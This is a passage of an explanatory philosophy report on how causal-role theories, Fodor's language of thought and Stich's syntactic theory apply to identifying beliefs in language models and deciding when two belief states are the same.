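# Identifying beliefs in neural networks by causal role, and when two such states are the same belief

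## What is a belief-like state, and what would it be to find one in a network?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief in this sense need not involve faith, doubt or even attention. Most people who went to school in Europe believe that Paris is the capital of France, even while they are asleep. Causal-role accounts, which took their modern form in the 1960s and 1970s, hold that an inner state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes in combination with other states. Because these accounts don't define belief in terms of brains, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to apply them to language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

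Ada grew up in Lyon and has been to Paris dozens of times. Bruno has never left Ohio and learned the name of the French capital from a quiz show. A language model was trained on text from a large part of the public internet. All three answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It is natural to say that Ada and Bruno share a belief. It is much less clear whether anything inside the model is a belief and, if so, whether it is the same one.

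### Attitudes, contents and vehicles

Belief belongs to a family of mental states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P": a subject, an attitude, and a sentence expressing a proposition. A proposition is, roughly, whatever a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation express the same one. Ada believes that proposition, while a proud citizen of Marseille might wish it were false. (For a language model even the S is doubtful. It could be the trained model, one running conversation, or a character that the model plays.)

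The proposition is the content of Ada's belief. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, which is some arrangement of nerve cells in Ada and some array of numbers in the model. Content and vehicle can vary independently. Two sentences in different languages can have the same content, and the printed word "Paris", which usually refers to the French capital, may well refer to a town in Texas when it appears in a Texas newspaper.

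Philosophers also distinguish tokens, which are particular occurrences, from types, which are kinds that several tokens can share. "Paris is Paris" contains two tokens of the word type "Paris". Ada's belief and Bruno's are two tokens, since a blow to Bruno's head could destroy his without affecting hers. Whether they are tokens of the same type is open to dispute.

This matters for anyone looking inside a network, because it is easy to find something less than a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI systems, need to know which proposition is involved and what attitude the system takes toward it, as well as which concepts are active. The concept of Paris is active in someone who judges that Paris is the capital of France, but also in someone who denies that Paris is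 the capital of Italy, or who supposes for the sake of argument that the French government has moved from Paris to Lyon.

### Belief as a causal role

Functionalism is the general doctrine behind causal-role accounts. A mental state is of the type it is because of its causal relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states, whatever it is made of. Hard drives are a useful comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows for the purpose: a hard drive can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it enters the right causal exchanges with a computer. Many functionalists endorse the doctrine about belief without ever listing the relations they have in mind. The encyclopedia lists four that recur in the literature, and the Paris example fits them as follows:

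- Inference causes belief. Bruno reads that the French parliament sits in the capital and that it sits in Paris, and he concludes that Paris is the capital.
- Perception causes belief. Ada looks at a road sign in good light and comes to believe that it points to Paris.
- Belief and desire together cause intention. Ada wants to see the capital, believes that the 8:04 train will take her there, and decides to catch it.
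- Belief causes assertion. When Bruno has no reason to lie, he says "Paris".

A language model fits this list unevenly. It makes assertions and often draws sensible inferences. But as Chalmers notes, a pure language model acts mainly by producing text. It also has no obvious counterpart to perception, unless reading a prompt counts as perceiving. This report therefore uses the cautious term "belief-like state" for a state that plays enough of the causal role of belief to be a candidate, whether or not it is belief in the full human sense. Chalmers similarly uses the term "generalised propositional attitudes", which is broad enough to cover a thermostat registering that the room is at 60 degrees and allows research to proceed without first settling whether machines have minds.

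Defining belief by its causal role can seem circular. Ada catches the train only because she wants to see the capital, so the definition of belief mentions desire, and any definition of desire will mention belief. The logical behaviourists, an earlier school, had this problem when they tried to define each mental state by outward behaviour alone, since someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define all the mental terms at once. In his example, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, then describes at length what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand them, because X is whoever did the things the detective says X did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, and nobody else did,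 then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

Common-sense psychology can take the place of the detective's story. With a toy theory of two clauses, the method runs:

1. *State the theory.* For any p, A and E: having p in plain view tends to cause **belief** that p; and **belief** that doing A would bring about E, together with **desire** for E, tends to cause doing A.
2. *Replace each mental term by a variable and say that something fills the places.* There are an x and a y such that, for any p, A and E: having p in plain view tends to cause x towards p; and x towards "doing A would bring about E", together with y towards E, tends to cause doing A.
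3. *Define.* Belief is whatever fills the place of x, and desire is whatever fills the place of y.

Let t stand for the theory's list of mental terms and x for a matching list of variables. Replacing t with x turns the theory T[t] into ∃x T[x], called its Ramsey sentence after Frank Ramsey. The mental terms are then defined by t = the unique x such that T[x]. This definition is not circular, because its right-hand side contains no mental terms. If a physiologist later discovers that neural state N fills the role the theory gives to belief in humans, it follows deductively that human belief is N.

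Lewis treats the theory as a cluster of platitudes, most of which must hold, and accepts the nearest fit if it is near enough. This leaves room for belief-like states that fit the theory imperfectly, though deciding what is near enough is a judgement call. He also requires the fit to be unique. If two sets of states satisfied the theory equally well, the word "belief" would name neither of them, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers could easily contain rival candidates.

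Functionalists disagree about what the definition picks out. Lewis identified belief with the state that occupies the role, so Ada's belief would be a neural state and the model's, if it has any, would be a computational one. Others identify belief with the higher-level property of having some state in that role, and Ada and the model could both have that same property.

They also disagree about which theory to put in line one. Lewis used only platitudes that everyone knows. Psychofunctionalists, among them Jerry Fodor, use the findings of empirical psychology, which sets a stricter test for anything that isn't human. (Fodor also held that a belief is a relation to a sentence in an inner language, mentalese.) The choice can decide whether machines have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main theories of belief and desire and concludes that, on a wide range of them, language agents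 (systems built around a language model) can have both. But it grants that a psychofunctionalist may disagree, because these agents work so differently from humans on the inside.

Dispositionalists and interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, and that the inner machinery is incidental. On this view, one can identify beliefs without looking inside the network. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take roughly this approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer a single hidden variable from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts them well enough to be useful. This is good evidence of belief-like behaviour, but it does not show whether one inner state produces the behaviour or many unrelated ones do, which a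 causal-role theorist who takes beliefs to be inner causes needs to know.

### Inside a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers, with connections between them. Each connection has a number attached, its weight. A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, little by little over a vast number of examples, until the network does its task well. For a language model the task is, to begin with, predicting the next piece of text. (Engineers call these pieces tokens too, an unlucky clash with the philosophers' word.)

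Suppose the model receives the prompt "The capital of France is". It turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates these vectors by mixing in information from the rest of the prompt. The last layer's output yields a probability for every possible next piece, with "Paris" at or near the top. An activation vector is the list of values that a group of units takes during this computation. The model computes new activation vectors for every prompt, using the same weights it had at the end of training.

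In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for Paris, and each of those units also takes part in other patterns. How distributed a given model's representations are is an empirical question. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports individual units in the model Qwen2.5-7B that respond selectively to one person or place. Suppressing them impaired the model's recall of facts about that person or place, and activating a single unit was often enough to restore that recall. The effect was weaker in other model families.

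The contrast between weights and activations lines up with an old distinction about belief. Ada rarely thinks about the status of Paris. When she does, her belief is occurrent, or active; the rest of the time it is dispositional, or stored. Chalmers uses the same Parisian example and draws the parallel: in a neural network, active attitudes would lie in the activations and stored ones in the weights. (Ada also believes, in a sense, that Paris is not the capital of Peru, although she has never considered the matter. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit or implicit, and usually say that they need only be quickly derivable from what a person has stored.)

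The parallel is good as a first approximation, but a model can store a fact without being able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that when leading models get facts wrong, they have usually encoded the fact but fail to recall it when asked. These failures are most common with rare facts and reversed questions, such as asking which country has Paris as its capital. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding a cue to think step by step improved models' recall of facts by a statistically significant amount. People also need the right prompt to recall some of what they believe.

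A harder problem for the parallel is that a stored belief may not be a single state. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model relies on different weights for the same fact in different tasks. Some theorists say the same of humans. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes models of memory in which one person holds several redundant copies of a belief, each linked to a different set of associations.

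### Probes and interventions

Most philosophical theories of representation appeal to information, use, or both. On the information condition, a state represents a thing partly because that thing reliably causes it. On the use condition, the state must also steer later processing in ways that suit the thing. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how researchers test whether an activation vector meets both conditions. In their example, a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and the hypothesis is that some activation vector represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

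To test for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the vector. If it succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the vector carries the information. Carrying information is not enough for representation in any demanding sense. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a state can carry information relevant to a system's goals, in an easily readable format, without the system using it.

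Researchers also intervene by changing the vector and observing the output. If deleting the information about grammatical number causes verb errors, the model was relying on that information. The model's mistakes allow a finer test. Suppose the model writes "are" after a singular subject and the probe reads "plural" from the vector. If shifting the vector towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is fair evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The capacity for error matters because a belief, unlike a mere effect of the world, can be false. Millière and Buckner add that the experiment alone cannot establish what the state is supposed to track. That requires a theory of content, which usually appeals to how training shaped the state.

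Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the method to beliefs about the capital of France. They take a functionalist view of belief and study only states active within a single context. A typical prompt says that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital. While the model reasons, the researchers copy its activation vectors into a separate run of the same model, which is prompted to describe what each vector represents, and they count how often "Paris" or "New York" appears in the descriptions. The relative frequency of the two names predicted the final answer. Amplifying the representation of one city steered the answer to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, across two models and two tasks.

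This is evidence that the model uses the information as well as carrying it, but it is less clear that the state is a *belief that Paris is the capital*. The researchers define beliefs as representations of concepts, and a vector that yields the word "Paris" might represent the city without representing that it is the capital. Averaging over the whole course of the reasoning helps, because a passing mention, such as a denial, then counts for little. But the final answer is only one of the effects that make up a belief's causal role. A model with a belief-like state that New York is the capital of France should also place the French parliament in New York. Other researchers have looked for a truth direction, along which a probe separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction would mark the attitude regardless of the topic.

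### Identification and identity

Two different questions can hide in "Has the model got the belief that Paris is the capital of France?"

The identification question has two parts: what makes a state a belief, and what makes it the belief that p. Lewis's method can answer the first without answering the second. In a footnote he treats belief as one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. The variables for propositions in his toy theory then range over all propositions alike, so the definition distinguishes belief from desire but doesn't explain what ties a particular state of Ada's to Paris rather than to Lyon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) sets out the usual functionalist reply, conceptual role semantics. On this view, a state is the belief that p if its causal links to other beliefs and desires mirror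 the inferential and practical links that p has to other propositions.

The identity question is what makes two belief-like states the same belief. It arises for Ada and Bruno, Ada at ten and at fifty, one model in two conversations, two models with different training, and any of these models and Ada. Comparing vehicles will not settle it, since functionalists allow one belief to have many kinds of vehicle. Two people can also give the same answer without clearly sharing a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both believe that salmon are fish, one of whom also believes that whales are fish. They may not have exactly the same belief about salmon. The same difficulty arises if Bruno thinks that a capital is by definition a country's largest city. He and Ada would both say "Paris", but he would infer things from it that she would not, and if France moved its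 government to Lyon, he would keep saying "Paris" after she had stopped.

How we identify a belief therefore affects which states we can count as the same belief. Someone who wants to distinguish a belief about the French capital from a mere association between the words "France" and "Paris" will require the state to play a rich role in inference and action. If that whole role fixes the content, then Bruno's state differs in content from Ada's, and the model's probably differs from both.

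## What does Fodor's account say a belief is?

Jerry Fodor, whose 1975 book *The Language of Thought* revived the idea of mentalese, answered the two parts of the identification question separately. In his view, causal role settles whether a state of Ada's is a belief, a desire or a hope, while what the state is about depends on how the symbols in her head connect to the world. If he is right to separate the two, Bruno could share Ada's belief despite his odd ideas about capitals.

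### A relation to a sentence in the head

Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, gives the account in its general form. For any subject S, attitude A and proposition P:

> S has attitude A towards P if and only if there is a relation R and a mental representation M such that (a) S bears R to M, and (b) M means that P.

The relation R has to be specific to belief. Hoping also relates Ada to a representation with the right meaning, so if any relation would do, she would believe everything she hoped for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* therefore pairs each attitude with its own relation. For belief, S believes that P if and only if S bears the belief relation to some mental representation that means that P. Fodor adds that the representation is a sentence of mentalese, with words as parts, and that its meaning depends on what the words mean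 and how they fit together.

Belief thus relates three things: a person, a symbol and a proposition. The symbol is a physical thing in the person's brain, so it can have effects. The older view included only the person and the proposition, and Aydede points out that it is hard to see how a proposition, which is an abstract object, could cause Ada to board a train.

Fodor also thought that psychology needed mental states to vary in exactly two ways, by representation and by relation. *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, uses the example of thinking that Marvin is melancholy. Changing the representation gives the thought that Sam is melancholy, while keeping the representation and changing the relation gives the hope or the doubt that Marvin is.

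Philosophers usually picture the belief relation as a "belief box", a metaphor that Aydede credits to Stephen Schiffer. A sentence is in Ada's belief box if it plays the computational role of a belief, and in her desire box if it plays that of a desire, so the boxes need not be places in the brain. If the mental sentence I AM IN PARIS is in her belief box, it makes her expect the Seine to be nearby, and seeing a Lyon street sign should remove it. If the same sentence is in her desire box, it makes her look up trains, and seeing the sign doesn't tend to remove it.

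The definition is too strong as a description of how people ordinarily talk, because tacit beliefs, such as Ada's belief that Paris is not the capital of Peru, probably involve no mental sentence. Fodor limits the definition to core cases, in which the attitude is an actual episode in a causal process. Daniel Dennett objected that attributing a belief can be useful even when there is no such sentence. A chess programmer had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

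Fodor's reply distinguishes representations from the rules that operate on them. The program represents positions on the board, but it never uses a rule about the queen. It only plays as if it did, so this isn't a core case. Similarly, if a language model regularly acts as though P were true, but researchers can find nothing in it that means P, then on Fodor's view they have found a tendency and not yet a belief.

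### How syntax can do the work of reasons

Thoughts cause other thoughts, often in a sensible order. Someone who believes that the museum is shut if it is Monday, and learns that it is Monday, tends to conclude that the museum is shut. It is puzzling how a purely physical process could be sensitive to which conclusions follow from which beliefs.

Fodor models his explanation on the computer. His "formality condition" holds that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, roughly their shape, and not to their meaning, reference or truth. A machine can draw the museum inference by matching shapes. It scans for a string of the form IF X THEN Y, checks whether a copy of X occurs on its own, and if so writes down Y. The machine needs no information about museums, but if both inputs are true, so is the output. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*,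 Fodor thought the most important fact we know about minds is that they tend to get from true thoughts to other true thoughts.

Actions can come about in the same way. Suppose that Ada is at home in Lyon one morning.

1. Her desire box contains ADA SEES THE CAPITAL.
2. Her belief box contains IF ADA CATCHES THE 8:04 THEN ADA SEES THE CAPITAL.
3. A process compares the boxes. Whenever the part of a belief after THEN has the same shape as a sentence in the desire box, the process copies the part after IF into an intention box.
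4. ADA CATCHES THE 8:04 is now in the intention box. Sentences there control action, and Ada walks to the station.

Step 3 doesn't depend on what CAPITAL means. If the same squiggle replaced the word in both boxes, Ada would still catch the train. Yet she does what her belief and desire give her reason to do, because the two sentences share a part. The shared part also explains why these two states lead her to go to the station rather than, say, to want an ice cream.

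The example leaves out the ticket price, Ada's other desires and the chance of a strike, all of which a realistic process would have to weigh. It also assumes that the rule in step 3 is a good one, though an equally mechanical process could copy the wrong half of the conditional or add a NOT. So Fodor has shown how a physical system could act for reasons, but not how a particular brain or network came to have sensible rules. Fodor didn't think the theory explained every aspect of human rationality.

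A process that responds only to the form of its symbols will run the same way even if the symbols are about nothing. Fodor's example in *Methodological Solipsism* is Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which followed instructions to move blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans in more or less ordinary English. Fodor observes that all the program's beliefs were false, since there were no blocks, and that this made no difference to its operation. Similarly, when a machine answers a baseball question by printing that Robin Roberts won 28 games, he says the printout is about Roberts only because a programmer chooses to read it that way. By contrast, he suggests that his own thoughts about Roberts are about Roberts because of how the two men are causally situated in the world.

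### How a mental word gets its meaning

Fodor said in 1987 that he was assuming a functional theory of believing, but not of believing that P. Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, illustrates the difference with two people. Jean hopes that it will snow on Sunday because he wants to ski, and Jeanne fears that it will because she wants to plant petunias. When both come to believe that it will snow, he is delighted and she is miserable, so the hope and the fear have different causal roles even though they have the same content.

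Fodor had earlier accepted that a concept's links to other concepts help to fix its content. He gave up this view because he could find no principled way to separate the inferences that make a concept what it is from those that merely reflect a person's opinions. Without one, any eccentric opinion could change a concept's content. George Berkeley thought that chairs were mental, and Fodor saw no reason to conclude that Berkeley lacked the concept of a chair or of the mental. By the same reasoning, Bruno can have the concept of a capital while believing that a capital has to be the largest city.

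If inferences don't fix the meaning of a mental word, perhaps its causes do. On the simplest causal theory, the mentalese word DOG means *dog* because dogs cause it to occur. But a fox in bad light can cause it too. If a symbol means whatever causes it, then DOG means *dog or fox*, and someone who applies it to the fox makes no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is serious because it leaves the theory with no room for error.

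Fodor's solution is asymmetric dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out three conditions, which for DOG come to this:

1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. If anything else causes DOG, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs do not cause DOG only because the other thing does.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and is not merely a fact about how the connection arose.

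Foxes trigger Bruno's DOG because they can look like dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too. But if Bruno learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop triggering DOG and dogs would still trigger it. So DOG means *dog*, and applying it to a fox is an error. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, and the third condition prevents that history from making salivation mean food.

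Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, argues that the asymmetry depends on judging its two claims by different rules. In his example, shrews trigger someone's MOUSE because they look like mice. The first claim is that if mice didn't trigger MOUSE, shrews wouldn't either. This is true if we imagine that a mousey look no longer triggers MOUSE, but false if we imagine that a disease has changed what mice look like, since shrews would still have the mousey look. The second claim is that shrews could stop triggering MOUSE while mice continued to. Here we have to imagine that shrews no longer look like mice but that a mousey look still triggers MOUSE. Cummins admits that he has no decisive objection to using different rules for the two claims. He thinks the result may be a defensible definition but no longer explains why MOUSE means *mouse*.

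Language models make two other objections more pressing. The first is that every causal path from a dog to DOG runs through something nearer, such as a pattern of light on the retina. If there were only one such pattern, Fodor's conditions would imply that DOG means the pattern. For a text-only model, words take the place of retinal patterns. If people started calling dogs something else, the string "dog" would still trigger the same activation vector in the trained model. But if the string stopped triggering the vector, dogs could no longer trigger it through that string either. The conditions therefore seem to imply that the vector means the word rather than the animal. If dogs can trigger the vector through many words, such as "dog", "chien" and "spaniel", perhaps none of these routes is basic, in which case the theory assigns the vector no content.

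Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the other objection, that a well-placed microelectrode could trigger almost any brain event whether or not dogs could trigger it. Almost every mental word would therefore fail the second condition. Researchers do the equivalent to networks when they amplify an activation vector directly. Someone defending Fodor could rule out such interference as abnormal, but would have to say what counts as normal without appealing to what the symbol means.

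A similar worry about circularity applies to the theory as a whole. Foxes trigger DOG only because dogs do, and the obvious explanation is that DOG already means *dog* and Bruno has mistaken the fox for one. A theory of how DOG got its meaning can't use that explanation. Other causal theories appeal to evolution or learning instead, and none has won general agreement. Fodor's theory makes clear what an error would be, but it doesn't give researchers a method to work out the content of a network's states.

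### The vehicle and its role

If the content of a mental word is just what it refers to, two words for the same thing have the same content. But Oedipus was happy to marry Jocasta and would have been horrified to marry his mother. Jacob gives the example of the novelist Romain Gary, who also published under the name Ajar. François may believe that Gary had a moustache without believing that Ajar did, although both beliefs are about the same man.

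Fodor later answered by treating belief as a four-part relation between a person, a proposition, a vehicle and the vehicle's functional role. François has a mental sentence containing GARY in his belief box, but no matching sentence containing AJAR. The two sentences are different vehicles for the same proposition, so he can believe it through one and not the other. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn still defended a similar view in 2014, holding that a concept's identity depends on both its vehicle and what it applies to.

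The fourth term, functional role, makes it hard to say when two people have the same belief. Jacob imagines two people who each see a 400-kilogram bull charging at them. One gets out of the way. The other wants to go to heaven, believes that anyone trampled by a bull goes straight there, and stays put. Their beliefs about the bull can have the same content and the same type of vehicle, but they have different functional roles because they belong to different systems of belief. Fodor therefore has to say that the two people are in different belief states with the same content.

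Jacob raises a dilemma about functional role. If functional role is part of what gives the vehicle its causal power, then syntax alone does not determine what a belief does, contrary to the formality condition. If functional role is instead part of the content, then content is more than reference, and the rest of a person's beliefs can affect it, which Fodor wanted to deny.

The first option seems to require Fodor to give up much less. He would only have to drop the idea that a vehicle's own syntax settles its effects whatever else the person believes. He liked to compare a symbol's syntax to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it can open, but whether turning a key opens a particular door also depends on the door. The sentence about heaven has a syntax too, so the two sentences and the desire can together produce the difference in behaviour without any process responding to meaning.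 But "the same belief" could then mean either the same content or the same belief state, and Ada and Bruno might well share the content but not the state.

### Stich's syntactic theory

Fodor uses syntax to explain why Oedipus will marry Jocasta and not his mother. In 1983, Stephen Stich proposed leaving the explanation of all behaviour to syntax, in his syntactic theory of the mind. Devitt (1991) quotes his formulation in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*. Psychologists can map cognitive states onto abstract syntactic objects so that the objects' syntactic properties and relations describe how the states interact with one another, with stimuli and with behaviour. Stich held that psychology needs no other description of these states.

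Stich (1983) argues in *A Content Theory of Belief* that ordinary talk about belief instead sorts beliefs by content, by comparing them with the speaker's own. When Ada says that Bruno believes that Paris is the capital, she means roughly that he has a belief with the same content as the one that would typically lead her to say "Paris is the capital". This works well between neighbours, but it is an odd basis for a science, because it describes every mind by its likeness to whoever is speaking. Stich later recalled thinking that the cognitive psychology of the time did without content and was right to. One of his reasons was the autonomy argument: two people who are exactly alike inside will behave alike, so a difference in what their thoughts refer to should not matter to psychology.

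Fodor replied that Stich had confused two levels. Tall parents tend to have tall children. This law is about height, even though the mechanism behind it involves genes and being tall plays no part in it. In the same way, psychological laws can be about content while the mechanisms behind them respond only to syntax. Devitt thinks this kind of reply is too easy, since anyone could save a discredited theory by moving it to another level. He requires that the higher-level theory explain something the lower one doesn't, and that its properties depend on the lower-level ones in the right way. He argues that Fodor's theory meets neither requirement.

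Fodor has a stronger case on the first of these than Devitt allows. Ada, Bruno and a language model might use quite different symbols, yet when the goal is to see the French capital, they might all go to Paris or recommend going there. Only a generalisation about content would cover all three, but it would do so only if all three can have states with the same content.

Other critics doubt that Stich can have syntax without content. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, argues that there is no syntax without semantics. Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that Stich's theory has exactly the same structure as a theory on which a state's causal role inside the head fixes a kind of content. If Aydede is right, Stich's rejection of content changes less than it seems to.

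### Looking for either one in a network

A neural network trivially meets the formality condition because it only does arithmetic on numbers, but that does not give it a syntax. Devitt distinguishes formal properties from syntactic ones, which Fodor tends to conflate. For Devitt, formal properties belong to the symbol itself, like the shape of an ink mark or a pattern of switches. Syntactic properties, such as being a noun, depend on how the symbol relates to others in its system. Two printed copies of "Dad is cooking" have the same form but may differ in syntax, since Dad may be doing the cooking or being cooked. Likewise, two similar activation vectors might play different roles in a network, and two dissimilar ones might play the same role.

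A researcher who follows Fodor would first look for a vehicle that recurs whenever the model represents that Paris is the capital of France, and probably for parts of it that recur in other thoughts about Paris. (Whether belief needs such parts is a separate dispute.) The researcher would then look for the belief box by checking whether the vehicle affects the model's answers differently when the model accepts the claim than when it only supposes it or reports what somebody else hopes. A truth direction that tracked this difference might be part of the belief box. Finally, the researcher would need to show that a connection between the vehicle and Paris itself, outside the network, gives the vehicle that content.

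Stich's researcher could leave out the last step. They would need to find a mapping from the network's states to syntactic objects that predicts which states follow which. For example, if a prompt has put a model in a state of treating New York as the capital of France, the mapping should predict which further state results when that state combines with one corresponding to "the parliament sits in the capital". Labels like "New York" would be convenient names for states, but the explanation would work just as well with numbers.

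Fodor imagines that there are two lakes called Lake Erie, and that two people think "Lake Erie is wet", each about a different lake. Suppose that engineers train two copies of one network on word-for-word identical texts, written in two places about the two lakes, and the copies end up with identical weights. For Stich, the copies are in the same state. But on Fodor's causal theory, their thoughts about lakes, if they have any, differ in content, and no probe or intervention inside the networks could detect the difference.

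## When do two mental sentences count as the same belief?

Suppose Fodor is right, and Ada and Bruno each have a mentalese sentence in their belief box that means Paris is the capital of France. These sentences are two separate tokens. If Ada and Bruno have the same belief, the tokens must belong to the same type, so there must be a rule for sorting tokens into types. We can sort printed words by spelling, meaning or typeface, and each rule is useful for some purpose. Mental sentences are harder to sort because each of the obvious rules gives the wrong result in some cases.

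Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, considers three rules, which he calls ways of typing. Under each rule, a token in Ada's head and one in Bruno's belong to one type exactly when they have:

- the same meaning (semantic typing);
- the same physical properties (physical typing); or
- the same pattern of causes and effects inside the head (narrow functional typing).

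### Why people need to be able to share beliefs

Publicity is the requirement that different people, and one person at different times, can have the same belief. Communication seems to depend on it. When Bruno tells his sister that Paris is the capital of France and she believes him, she ends up believing what he believes.

Aydede puts more weight on explanation. We explain one another's behaviour with rough generalisations that cover many people, such as that people who want something and believe they can bring it about will try to. Suppose fifty people in Lyon board the 8:04 because they want to see the capital and believe that this train goes there. If no two of them had the same belief, we would need fifty separate explanations, and their all boarding the same train would look like a coincidence. A single generalisation can explain why they all boarded, but only if they share the relevant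 belief and desire.

Some philosophers deny that everyday explanations rely on such laws. Others accept the laws but deny that people must have identical attitudes to fall under them. Aydede mentions both views but assumes the standard picture without arguing for it. This assumption may be premature, because the most promising later proposals keep the laws while requiring people to share much less.

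### Typing by meaning

The simplest kind of semantic typing uses broad content. Two sentences have the same type if they are about the same things and would be true in the same circumstances. This makes beliefs easy to share. Ada and Bruno have different ideas about what makes a city a capital, but if their words refer to the same city, the same country and the same property, they have the same belief.

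The standard difficulty for typing mental symbols by reference is the case of Oedipus. Schneider's *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases* states a law that Oedipus seems to break: other things being equal, people who believe that they shouldn't marry Mother, and who don't want to, will try to avoid marrying her. Oedipus has the belief and the desire, but he tries to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. If a symbol's type depends only on whom it refers to, then JOCASTA and MOTHER are the same type in Oedipus's head, and he is trying to marry the woman he wants not to marry. Obviously he doesn't know who she is, but to say so we need a difference between his two symbols, and typing by reference doesn't provide one.

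In what philosophers call a Frege case, after the logician Gottlob Frege, someone thinks about one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. Aydede imagines a community that fears woodchucks but not groundhogs, although these are the same animal. He also points out that people are sometimes shocked to learn that *a* is *b*. If we classify mental sentences by what their terms refer to, it is hard to say what shocked them, because Oedipus's discovery that Jocasta was his mother would be the discovery that Jocasta was Jocasta.

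Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment raises another problem for sorting thoughts by reference. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Ada has a twin there who is exactly like her on the inside. When they are thirsty, they both say "I want water" and go to the tap, but their thoughts are about different liquids. Many philosophers conclude that broad content, which depends on what a thought refers to, misses a generalisation that covers both of them. Sorting by reference would therefore separate the twins' thoughts despite this similarity, as well as grouping together thoughts of Oedipus's that should be kept apart.

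I doubt that is the right way to put it for a reader who takes broad content seriously.

A law that thirsty people seek whatever they believe will quench their thirst covers both Ada and her twin, because quenching thirst is the same property on both planets. Laws can't be restated this easily to handle Oedipus, and Aydede also concentrates on Frege cases like his.

Ordinary judgement also often favours reference when two people's inner states match. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) avoids Twin Earth, which he thinks exasperates psychologists, and uses a less exotic case. Tom, a modern American, has heard a few things about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, a Victorian Englishman, has heard the same things about Reginald Angell-James, a fictional public figure also known as "Ike". Both men say that Ike was a politician who played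 a lot of golf, and their mental sentences have the same causal roles. Most people Stich asked were inclined to say that the beliefs differ. They were surer if Angell-James never played golf, so that Tom's belief is true and Dick's is false. Stich's survey was informal, and one noted psychologist told him the opposite, but no survey is needed to show that a true belief and a false one have different truth conditions.

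### Typing by physical properties

Physical typing can at least distinguish Oedipus's two symbols, since JOCASTA and MOTHER are presumably different patterns in his brain. It also fits Fodor's view that mental processes respond only to the form of symbols. The relevant properties can be fairly abstract, such as the shape shared by a letter A traced in sand and one pressed into wax.

Identifying beliefs by their physical patterns becomes a problem when we compare two brains. Aydede thinks it extremely unlikely that people who share a belief also share a physical pattern, though he admits that nobody has proved they don't. He sets physical typing aside without argument. Rupert (2008) gives some reasons for doubt in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*. The number of neurons and the connections between them vary greatly from person to person. A more abstract pattern, such as an attractor (a state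 towards which a system's activity tends to settle), probably differs too, because a person's attractors depend on their genes and past.

Physical typing could work in the unusual case of two copies of one language model, because they have the same weights and can compute the same activation vectors. But it would not help compare the model with Ada.

### Typing by causal role

Narrow functional typing classifies a symbol by how it interacts with other symbols, sensory stimulation and basic bodily movements. This separates JOCASTA from MOTHER, since only JOCASTA leads Oedipus to propose. It also puts Ada's thought about water in the same type as her twin's.

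The causal role has to include possible interactions as well as actual ones. Stich's example is Otto, who believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. Otto has never concluded that Socrates is mortal, but he would if he came to believe that Socrates was a man. On a causal-role account, this is enough for him to share the belief that all men are mortal with someone who has drawn that conclusion.

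Stich then describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her, and in her sixties she often talked about it. Later she began to lose her memory. A few weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. Almost everyone Stich told about her said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

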